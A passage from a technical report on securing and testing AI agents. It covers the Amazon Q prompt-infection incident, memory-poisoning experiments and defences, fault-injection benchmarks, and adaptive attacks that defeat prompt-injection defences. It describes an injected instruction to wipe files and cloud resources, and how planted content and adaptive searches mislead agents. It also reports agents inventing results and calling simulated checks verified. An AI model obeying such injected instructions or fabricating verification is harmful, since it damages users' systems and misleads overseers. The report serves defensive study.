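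Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to trace the attack. On 13 July, the attacker stored the harmful file apart from the main version of the code, then changed the packaging script to fetch it only when building for release, so ordinary test builds did not contain the file. Version 1.84.0 came out on 17 July, and Lazzaro (2025) reported in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* that it passed Amazon's verification.

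The added code was meant to start the Q agent with its permission requests turned off and tell it to "delete file-system and cloud resources", as quoted in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. CaMeL would probably not have helped, because the instruction replaced the user's request instead of arriving in a document.

AWS says that a syntax error made the code fail and that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. Wiz's *CodeBreach* adds that the code ran on users' machines before failing. The attacker told 404 Media that the error was deliberate and meant as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, none of Amazon's protections stopped the code from reaching users.

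The Stack quotes Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist, who doubted Amazon could know that no customer had lost data. The agent's instruction was to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, where Amazon could not see it. But AWS reached its conclusion by inspecting the code. If the error always stopped the code from working, as AWS found, Amazon did not need to search customers' computers.

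AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code, withdrew the bad version and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after version 1.84.0. It did not publish its bulletin until 23 July, hours after 404 Media's story. AWS also added extra protection to CodeBuild against programs that read credentials from memory, and advised customers not to automatically build code changes proposed by strangers.

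In August 2025, researchers at Wiz took over another AWS repository by reading a token from a process that the new protection had missed. Within 48 hours, AWS corrected the mistake that had let the researchers' proposal run, and it later protected that process too. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that nobody else had exploited the flaw. Wiz recommends preventing untrusted builds from running.

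### What signatures and build records prove

A digital signature on a program shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact file. It relies on a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, the compromised version, so a customer whose copy matches knows that it is exactly what Amazon released, but not that it is safe.

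A build record, also called provenance, covers an earlier stage. It states which source code, build service and settings produced a program. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard that defines three levels for such records:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
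| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the program after the build |
| 3 | Builds cannot affect each other or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

None of these levels shows that the source code is safe. If an attacker changes the official source, an uncompromised build service will still build a harmful program from it and correctly record the program's origin. For example, a perfect record for Amazon Q 1.84.0 would have listed Amazon's own repository as the source.

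Two attacks in 2026 produced harmful programs with valid build records. In one, in May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a maker of web development tools. They planted code in a cache, a store of files that several builds shared, and used it to steal the release process's credentials. According to SLSA (2026), the records were genuine, but the build service did not meet the level 3 requirement to isolate builds from each other. The attackers had not altered the official source, so an independent rebuild from it would have produced a different, clean package and exposed the attack.

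Attackers took over a Red Hat employee's account through another malicious extension for Visual Studio Code. On 29 May, they used the account to add malicious code to the company's repositories. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised 32 packages. Unit 42, a security research group, notes that the build records were accurate because Red Hat's own system had built the packages. Rebuilding from the source named in those records would have reproduced the malicious code.

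Defending against attacks on source code requires controls on how the code is changed. The current version of SLSA adds records of how each change entered a repository, including whether someone reviewed it. A user's software could then refuse any release built from unreviewed changes, but a reviewer can still approve a well-disguised malicious change. This check would probably have blocked the Red Hat packages, whose changes had bypassed review. It might also have blocked Amazon Q 1.84.0, though Zenity Labs could not establish how the attacker's change reached the main version of the code.

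These checks matter more when agents choose software themselves. Randall Degges of the security company Snyk told Lazzaro that coding agents often install outside packages as they work, which exposes users to malicious packages that the users didn't choose.

### How false memories enter

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to its software by putting false or hostile content where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a shared file. The agent saves a note about the content and retrieves the note during a later task, when it may no longer have the original email or file in view. Retrieval usually selects memories that resemble the current request and, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, does not check whether they are trustworthy.

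Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about their users. Warnings in the assistants' prompts protected them inconsistently. An agent's design also affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found that the one easier to poison saved information more freely and loaded its memory automatically in each session.

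Published success rates vary widely. One early attack reportedly planted its content more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the tests largely used idealized conditions. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how much the result depends on the model. Six models each acted as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 simulated sessions. Across five versions of this workload, each model encountered 150 planted items. Some contradicted what the user had said, some supplied a detail the user never gave, and others were standing instructions to send copies of material to an outsider.

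Motwani tested three arrangements. In the first, memories carried no record of their source. In the second, the orchestrator labelled each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the label to the model. In the third, the orchestrator also enforced the labels. An attack counted as successful if the agent later used the false detail in a real action or carried out the planted instruction.

| Model | Planted items saved | Success without labels | Success with labels shown | Success with labels enforced |
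|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Most of the difference between models came from what they chose to save. Once a model had saved a planted item, the attack usually worked. But caution also led GPT-6 Luna to save none of the eight genuine account numbers that arrived in outside documents.

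When models could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, they chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted memories were available for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. Labels alone therefore protect an agent only if its model follows them.

The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher rates than these. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is the kind of benchmark that Chu found missing in April. It inserts one hostile text into one tool result, then tracks the agent through later tasks in 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, and tailoring the text to each system made the attacks more successful.

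### Enforcing where a memory came from

Motwani's enforced version follows these rules:

- The orchestrator never merges trusted and untrusted memories.
- A detail that the user stated takes priority over any other.
- An untrusted memory cannot start an action by itself.
- If an action would use an untrusted detail, the user sees its source and must confirm it first. A confirmed detail becomes trusted.

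Suppose someone claims by email that the printing firm has a new bank account. The agent may save the account number, but it must show the manager the number and the source email before paying. In the main test, the simulated user wrongly approved one in ten of the planted details it saw, and these mistakes account for all the successful attacks on Llama. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%.

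When there were no attacks, the defence reduced the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. For most of the remaining requests, the agent had to ask the user a question or get confirmation, because suppliers sometimes do change their bank details by email. In a few, the agent had lost the correct detail, for example because untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. This is a moderate loss for an agent that makes payments, but a stricter approach can cause a much larger one. Motwani cites a study in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

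Showing labels without enforcing them reduced some models' performance even more. Gemini's rate of unaided correct answers fell from 100% to 70%. Without the rule against merging, the orchestrator combined the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same topic. The combined entry was given the lower trust level, so the agent soon asked the user the same question again.

A label also has to stay attached when an agent rewrites the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent's summary of a hostile web page can look like one of the agent's own harmless notes. In Motwani's experiment, deleting old tool results while keeping the model's notes about them did not reduce attacks. The orchestrator therefore has to pass each source's label to everything the model writes from that source, and it must not take the label from the text itself. *Securing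 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which one planted line usually defeated a check that trusted labels stated in the text.

### Why an old checkpoint may not help

Suppose the printing firm's false account number gets past these protections:

| Date | Event | Is the false number in memory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The manager gives the agent the real number; the orchestrator saves checkpoint A | No |
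| 3 March | The agent reads a forged email and saves the false number | Yes, in a note |
| 8 March | The orchestrator saves checkpoint B | Yes, in a note |
| 10 March | The agent writes a summary of all suppliers' details | Yes, in a note and a summary |
| 12 March | The agent pays €480 to the false account | Yes, in a note and a summary |
| 15 March | The orchestrator saves checkpoint C | Yes, in a note and a summary |
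| 20 March | The printer asks why it has not received the money | Yes, in a note and a summary |

Checkpoint C is the newest, but restoring it brings back both copies of the false number. Restoring checkpoint B brings back the original note, and the agent could use it to write the same summary again.

Checkpoint A is clean, but restoring it would erase 19 days of legitimate memories, possibly including records of other payments. The forged email is still in the mailbox, so the agent might read it and save the false number again.

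### Cleaning up a poisoned memory

For a more selective repair, the operator first stops the agent and copies its memory and logs to preserve the evidence. The operator then works backwards from the harm to find the first bad entry. The payment on 12 March relied on the summary, which relied on the note, which came from the forged email. Deleting only the summary would leave the note in place. The search is harder when no single entry looks wrong. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that some harmful effects appear only when an agent retrieves several memories together or meets a particular trigger.

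The next step is to find everything derived from the email. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which later tasks copy its content into new entries. A search for the false number would find exact copies but might miss a note that says "the printer has changed banks". *MemLineage* (2026) therefore stores links between each memory and those it came from. Motwani found that retracting a hostile source worked only if the record of that source had survived the agent's note-taking. Without such records, the operator may have to treat everything written since 3 March as suspect.

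The operator can delete the note, because it contains nothing else. The summary also holds correct details about other suppliers, so rebuilding it from the remaining trusted notes is better. In a benchmark Motwani cites, careless repairs often removed harmless memories along with the malicious one. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories instead of deleting them. That may suit uncertain cases, but a known false account number should be deleted, because even a weakened entry could be the best match for a later request.

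The operator must also block or remove the forged email before the agent reads it again. Other copies may exist outside the memory store. The server that runs the model can keep internal data from text that the orchestrator has already discarded. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of open models in which this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the server's cache fixed all 25.

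After correcting the memory, the operator still has to ask the bank to recover the €480, pay the printer, and check every other action that used the false account number. If the agent sent the number to a colleague or another agent, they need a correction too. Before the agent resumes payments, the operator can give it the printer's invoice in a test environment and check which account it chooses.

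### Keeping a log that reveals changes

This investigation depends on records that the attacker has not altered. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the orchestrator write a record whenever information moves between the model's text, its memory and the outside world. The agent cannot edit the store that holds these records, and each record includes a hash that depends on the one before:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), e(t))

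Here e(t) is the entry at position t, H is the hash function and h(t) is the resulting hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Three entries from the example would look like this:

| t | Entry e(t) | Hash h(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March: the manager gives the printer's account number, ending in 301 | H(h(0), e(1)) |
| 2 | 3 March: the agent saves a new number, ending in 774, from an email | H(h(1), e(2)) |
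| 3 | 12 March: the agent pays €480 to the account ending in 774 | H(h(2), e(3)) |

Suppose the attacker later changes the second entry to say that the manager supplied the new number. Anyone who recalculates h(2) will get a different value from the one in the log. The attacker could replace h(2), but h(3) depends on it and would no longer match. The same check reveals a missing entry in the middle of the log, an inserted entry, or a change in the order of entries.

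An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash after the change. The operator therefore needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach. With that copy, the operator can also tell if someone has removed the last entry, which checking the chain alone would miss because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The operator cannot use the copy to detect an action that the orchestrator never logged.

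The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the orchestrator wrote it. The second entry accurately records the false account number in the email, and the hash protects it just as well as it would protect a true one. The log still helps, because it shows when the number arrived and which email it came from. Shah and Kathrotia treat checking whether a new memory is true as an open problem unless a suitable test exists. Running a program can show whether a note about its output is correct, but no calculation can show which account belongs to the printer. The manager would have to call the firm, using a phone number that did not come from the email.

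## Testing with injected faults, and what real failed runs look like

Recovery code runs only when something goes wrong, so it can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. Fault injection tests it sooner by causing faults on purpose. Netflix made the practice well known as chaos engineering with Chaos Monkey, a tool that caused failures in the company's live systems. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposed it for groups of language-model agents, and several research groups published tools for it in 2026. Their tests show fairly well how agents cope with a broken tool or a lost message. But in the failed runs that researchers have studied closely, the failure usually began with an agent's own mistake, which most of these tests do not reproduce.

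### How a fault-injection experiment works

Suppose a company wants to know how its invoice agent copes when the mail search returns only half of an email. Its engineers could test this as follows:

1. They build a simulated mailbox and bank, write 100 invoice tasks, and define success as exactly one payment of the right amount to the right account.
2. They put a small program, the interceptor, between the orchestrator and the tools. At first it passes everything on unchanged.
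3. They run all 100 tasks this way to get a baseline.
4. They set the interceptor to cut the first search result in half, then run the same tasks with the same model and settings. The logs confirm whether the fault actually occurred in each run.
5. They compare each faulty run with its matching baseline run. They record whether the agent noticed the fault, whether it repaired the damage, how many extra calls it made and whether it completed the task.

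If the agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in the baseline, and 63 of those 90 with the fault, the fault caused it to fail 27 of the 90, or 30%. The ten tasks it failed in the baseline do not count, because the fault cannot have caused those failures.

Language models vary from run to run, so a matched pair can also differ by chance. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software. Runs took 48.1 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 13.9 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average. The delay may have caused extra work in those runs, or they might have been long without it. Comparing baseline runs with one another would help to tell which.

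Engineers also need to decide in advance what result is good enough. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises them to write down, for each kind of failure, which fallback should start, how much quality may drop and how long recovery may take. It recommends repeating the experiments at least once a month.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents in three ways at once. Its measure of consistency is

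pass^k = Pr(all k runs of a task succeed)

An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row (pass^2) and only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8). This matters to a company whose agent does the same job every day.

The second measure, written ε, is how much the test rewords the request. At level 0, the agent receives the original wording. Level 0.1 uses synonyms, other date formats and a different order of conditions, and level 0.2 adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The correct outcome is the same at every level, so ordinary code can check the final state of the simulated service. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the database holds one flight at 300 and another at 500. The agent passes if Bob ends up with a confirmed seat on the cheaper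 one.

The third measure, λ, is how often tools fail. At level 0.2, the test injects a fault into 17.5% of tool calls. Half of these faults are timeouts or temporary rate limits, and the rest are partial replies, changed data formats and stale data. The three measures combine into

R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k over all tasks, at rewording level ε and fault level λ

Gupta ran 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. Gupta ran each combination only twice, so the results cover pass^2 but not longer series. This came to 480 runs per model, and tests of individual fault types added another 320.

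Rewording alone lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at level 0.2, which is 14 more failures in 160 runs. GPT-4o's results were within two percentage points of Gemini's at each level, although it cost 82 times as much. With rewording and tool faults together, Gemini's reliability fell to 84%.

The tests of individual faults, all at level 0.2, gave these results:

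| Injected faults | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 |
| Partial replies only | 78 of 80 |
| A mixture | 77 of 80 |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 |

Rate limits caused only two more failures than the mixture of faults, which is too small a difference to establish Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most harm or the suggestion that varied faults may help agents adapt. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. That gap between the agent designs could also easily arise by chance, though it may mean that self-review gets in the way of a simple retry.

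These recovery figures also count only explicit errors, such as timeouts and rate limits. They leave out the faults that are hardest to notice, such as truncated or stale replies, which can also make a run fail.

The injected timeouts are also unusually harmless. The test returns an error message without running the tool, so a retry can never repeat an action. Real timeouts can occur after the service has acted, which is how Li's agents duplicated payments. A result of 79 out of 80 is therefore weak evidence of how reliably an agent that moves money would handle real timeouts.

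### Faults in messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger experiment on groups of agents. In each group, a worker gathers evidence, such as a table from a website, and other agents check it and decide. The researchers injected faults into the request to the worker, tool results, and the worker's handover of its evidence. They used 100 tasks, three models and three ways of arranging the agents, and ran each combination three times. In the main experiment, 15,882 runs received the planned fault.

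Of these runs, 80.2% failed. That figure includes tasks that the agents could not do even without a fault. Success was also defined strictly, and some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer. In one run, the agents answered correctly but failed because their evidence lacked three required fields.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, and the share depended heavily on the type of fault:

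| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the message altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

Software can detect when a lost message leaves an agent waiting, but a partial message arrives in a valid format, and the next agent proceeds with the incomplete information.

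Groups recovered mainly when they could get the lost information again. In website administration tasks, the worker looked things up repeatedly. In 110 runs, one model's groups lost a result while the worker was still doing this. Of those runs, 82 later received another table, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs that received no further table failed. Losing the finished evidence was worse because the worker had stopped looking things up by then.

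Success rates also varied widely between arrangements of the agents. In two arrangements, the evidence had only one route, and groups succeeded in about 3% of faulty runs. In the third, called Flat, the worker also sent its evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision, and groups succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs. The interceptor never interfered with this second copy in the main experiment, so the result shows the value of an undamaged copy more than of the arrangement itself. When the fault struck before the worker had produced its evidence, success rates in the three arrangements differed by less than one percentage point.

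On a matched set of faulty runs, changing the model turned between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures into successes, while using the Flat arrangement turned between 19.3% and 27.0%.

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence contains what the task needs and fetches it again if not. In the main test, resending and discarding raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages. Checking the evidence raised it from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence carried the wrong identity. Of 106 failures without protection, the first protection repaired 72 and the second repaired the other 34, with no overlap, so a group of agents needs both.

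The evidence check stopped working when the fault also damaged the new copy. With a single route, the protected group succeeded in all 18 runs if only the original handover was faulty, and in none of 18 if the replacement was faulty too. The Flat arrangement still worked in that case, but failed in all 18 runs once the fault reached every route. Fetching evidence again doesn't help if it comes through the same broken connection or from the same compromised source.

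Checking only the final results can also miss errors made during a run. In one set of tests with the Flat arrangement, every faulty run succeeded even without protection, yet an agent had accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of them.

### Where other tools inject faults

Other tools inject faults into different parts of an agent system. AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) intercepts web traffic between an agent and the service that runs its model. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes what agents are told and what they tell each other. The tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues used on ChatDev, llmmas-otel, also records each run so that engineers can compare faulty and normal runs step by step.

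| Tool | Where it injects faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentChaos | Replies from the model service | Server errors, empty replies, replies cut off at 30% of their length |
| MAS-FIRE | Prompts, agents' outputs, routing of messages | Contradictory instructions, false facts, endless message loops |
| llmmas-otel | Messages between agents, tool calls, model calls | Delays, dropped messages, missing tools, malformed replies |

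AgentChaos can inject a fault into one call, the first three calls, random calls or every call. Its results resemble those of Zhou and colleagues. Cut-off replies lowered success more than server errors did, because agents often noticed the errors and retried. Cut-off replies were also the hardest faults to trace, and automatic diagnosis identified them only 4.3% of the time.

MAS-FIRE shows that a more capable model can be less resilient. The researchers told a checking agent to trust everything another agent wrote, then inserted mistakes into that other agent's work. With GPT-5, the agents completed 6.3% of the tasks they could do without faults, because the checker obeyed the instruction. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model that often ignored the instruction, they completed 70.6%.

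### How much a clean test proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean runs, a failure rate of about 10% is still possible, and after 300 clean runs, about 1%. An operator who wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean runs. The 18 successes out of 18 in Zhou and colleagues' test are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 15%, though the approximation gives 17% because it is less exact for small n. A failure raises the bound, so ReliabilityBench's 79 successes out of 80 are compatible with a rate as high as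 about 6%.

Repeated runs of the same task count for less, because they are not independent. Imagine an agent that always misreads invoices in one unusual layout. Running it 30 times on each of ten ordinary invoices gives 300 clean results and never reveals the problem. The formula for correlated votes gives a rough correction:

n(eff) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. With 300 runs, 30 per task and a correlation of 0.2, the test gives as much information as about 44 independent runs, and the upper bound is roughly 7% instead of 1%. If the task alone determines the result, the 300 runs give only as much information as ten. An operator therefore usually learns more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones. Zhou and colleagues allow for this in their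 main experiment by treating each task, with all its repeats, as one unit when they calculate the uncertainty.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred clean runs with brief timeouts give no bound for an outage that lasts all day. The rule does not hold against an attacker, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

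Researchers need records of complete failed runs to study how agents fail without injected faults. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 184 such records, called Who&When. The runs come from 127 groups of agents that tried to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code. For each run, three experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The labeling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Language models did much worse at the same task, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time.

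In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 88 of these runs and seven from another collection. In each run, they looked for the origin of the failure, meaning the earliest point where something went wrong that led to the bad result.

The mistake that led to the failure usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically appeared another two-thirds of the run later. In ten runs, the mistake came at the start, when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. In other runs, an agent invented a result or called a mapping service with the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key.

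In 68 runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents attempted a repair in 34. None of these repairs completely removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. The agents typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it returned in another form.

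That finding is less bleak than it sounds, because the collections contain only failed runs and so exclude most runs in which a repair worked completely. The study therefore shows how repairs go wrong but cannot measure how often they succeed.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. A design such as AgentRewind, which keeps a note about what went wrong, might do better in those 56 runs. The researchers also judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 70 runs. They based both estimates on reading the records and did not rerun the agents with these protections.

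### How far to trust the annotation

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields according to written instructions, without seeing the experts' labels. Whenever it named a step, it had to cite the exact place in the record so that a reader could check it. Ordinary software then confirmed that the answers had the right format.

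The main outside check compared Claude's choices with the experts' decisive steps in the 88 Who&When runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier choices need not be mistakes, since a false assumption can enter the plan several steps before an agent acts on it. The later choices are harder to reconcile with the experts' labels, so the researchers examined all 11 by hand. In most, the agents had fixed the mistake the experts chose, and a different mistake had caused the failure.

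No human annotators labeled the same runs using the same instructions, so we don't know how often people would agree with Claude's labels. Claude rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 runs. The researchers expect a human check to change some of the labels for the type of mistake, which were the hardest to assign. The general pattern of early mistakes is better supported, because the experts' labels also tend to fall before the end of the run.

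A text search of the whole corpus, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, showed that 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed group of agents, ended in the same crash. In these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed an agent other than the coordinating one in 21 of those 25.

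### How injected faults compare with natural ones

The table shows how the 95 failures began, with the most similar fault from the experiments described above:

| How the failure began | Runs | Most similar injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made a bad decision despite having enough information | 40 | Unworkable plans in MAS-FIRE |
| An agent invented a fact, a result or a check | 25 | False facts in MAS-FIRE |
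| An agent misread or ignored a result | 10 | Deleted messages in MAS-FIRE |
| Agents handed over work incorrectly | 8 | Altered messages in Zhou and colleagues' tests |
| The connection to a tool failed | 7 | Timeouts and malformed replies |
| The task description was defective | 4 | Vague or contradictory instructions in MAS-FIRE |
| Something outside the agents went wrong | 1 | Stale data in ReliabilityBench |

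Only eight failures began with a tool or the outside environment, where ReliabilityBench injects all its faults. Babu and Agrawal's tests on 100 synthetic tasks also focus on tools and the data they return. Good results on such tests therefore don't show that an agent can handle most of the ways these 95 runs went wrong.

Tool faults may still be common in practice, since they would rarely appear in a collection of failures if agents usually survived them. *AgentCheck* (2026), for instance, reports a pass rate of about nine in ten when tools failed to run properly, but only about half when they returned bad data. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied were also unlike much commercial work. They came from question answering and programming in closed test environments, and in 92 of the 95 no agent changed anything on a shared or outside system. The content-filter crashes show that a fault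 in an outside service can end a run that had already gone wrong for another reason.

Another way to make tests realistic is to copy the mix of faults that users report. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected problem reports from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the reports, and two researchers checked a sample of 117. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% lasted until somebody fixed them, and fewer than 1% were brief and went away by themselves.

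By contrast, a retry can solve at least half of ReliabilityBench's faults. The true share is probably between the two, since people seldom report a problem that disappears on the next attempt. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress test for this reason.

They injected it into 450 runs with two open models. A language model scored task completion, and the average fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and the software around it, so a test that checked only whether the agent finished would have missed most of the damage. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no more of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter one, although the data could not rule out a modest difference.

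Fault injection measures how likely an agent is to fail once a fault has occurred. To estimate how often it will fail in use, an operator also needs to know how common each fault is. If a task meets at most one fault, the failure rate due to faults is

r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₙqₙ

where r is the share of tasks that meet a given fault and q is the chance that this fault makes the task fail. Suppose timeouts affect 10% of tasks and cause failure in 1% of those, while partial results affect 2% of tasks and cause failure in 40%. Timeouts then spoil 0.1% of all tasks and partial results 0.8%, although partial results are five times rarer. Injection experiments can supply the values of q, but the values of r have to come from records of the agent's real work.

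Those records can also suggest better faults to inject. To imitate the failures that Wang and colleagues describe, engineers could put a false belief into an agent's plan at an early step, let a later tool result contradict it, and see whether the agent corrects the plan. For the invoice agent, the plan might name the wrong supplier while the invoice names the right one. A similar test in MAS-FIRE replaces true statements in agents' messages with plausible false ones. Under this fault, MetaGPT, a group of agents that write code, completed 45.3% of the tasks it could normally do when it used GPT-5, and 23.3% when it used DeepSeek-V3.

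## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of simulated timeouts can test how an agent handles timeouts, because real ones don't change in response to the agent's protections. Attackers do change their methods, yet researchers often test defences against prompt injection with a fixed list of attacks from earlier work. A good result shows only that those attacks failed, which may be because the defence learned their wording or because they no longer work on newer models even without a defence. CP-WBFT, the voting method that relies on confidence, also looked strong until researchers tested it with an agent that lied about its confidence.

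### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing defences against attackers who kept revising their attacks in response to the results. Ten of the defences faced prompt injections, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, faced jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make the model break its rules.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Successful adaptive attacks |
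|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the text the model reads | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90–94% for the others |
| Secret checks | Checks the text in a way the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel, 89% for MELON |

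The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the filters are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original papers on most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. For example, the reported rate for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo was 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%.

In all the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposes a text, sends it to the defended system, scores the result, and uses the most promising attempts to write new ones. For most of the agent tests, Nasr and colleagues used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new texts and another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. A second method, reinforcement learning, also retrained the attacking model based on what worked. Nasr and colleagues used a third method only on RPO. It calculates which changes in wording would help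 the attack most, but needs access to the defended model's internal workings.

The next table compares the search with one standard attack from AgentDojo:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
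| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every scenario without any defence. A developer who added a defence and again measured a 0% attack success rate could not have told whether the defence worked. The adaptive search showed that Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini but did almost nothing for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini.

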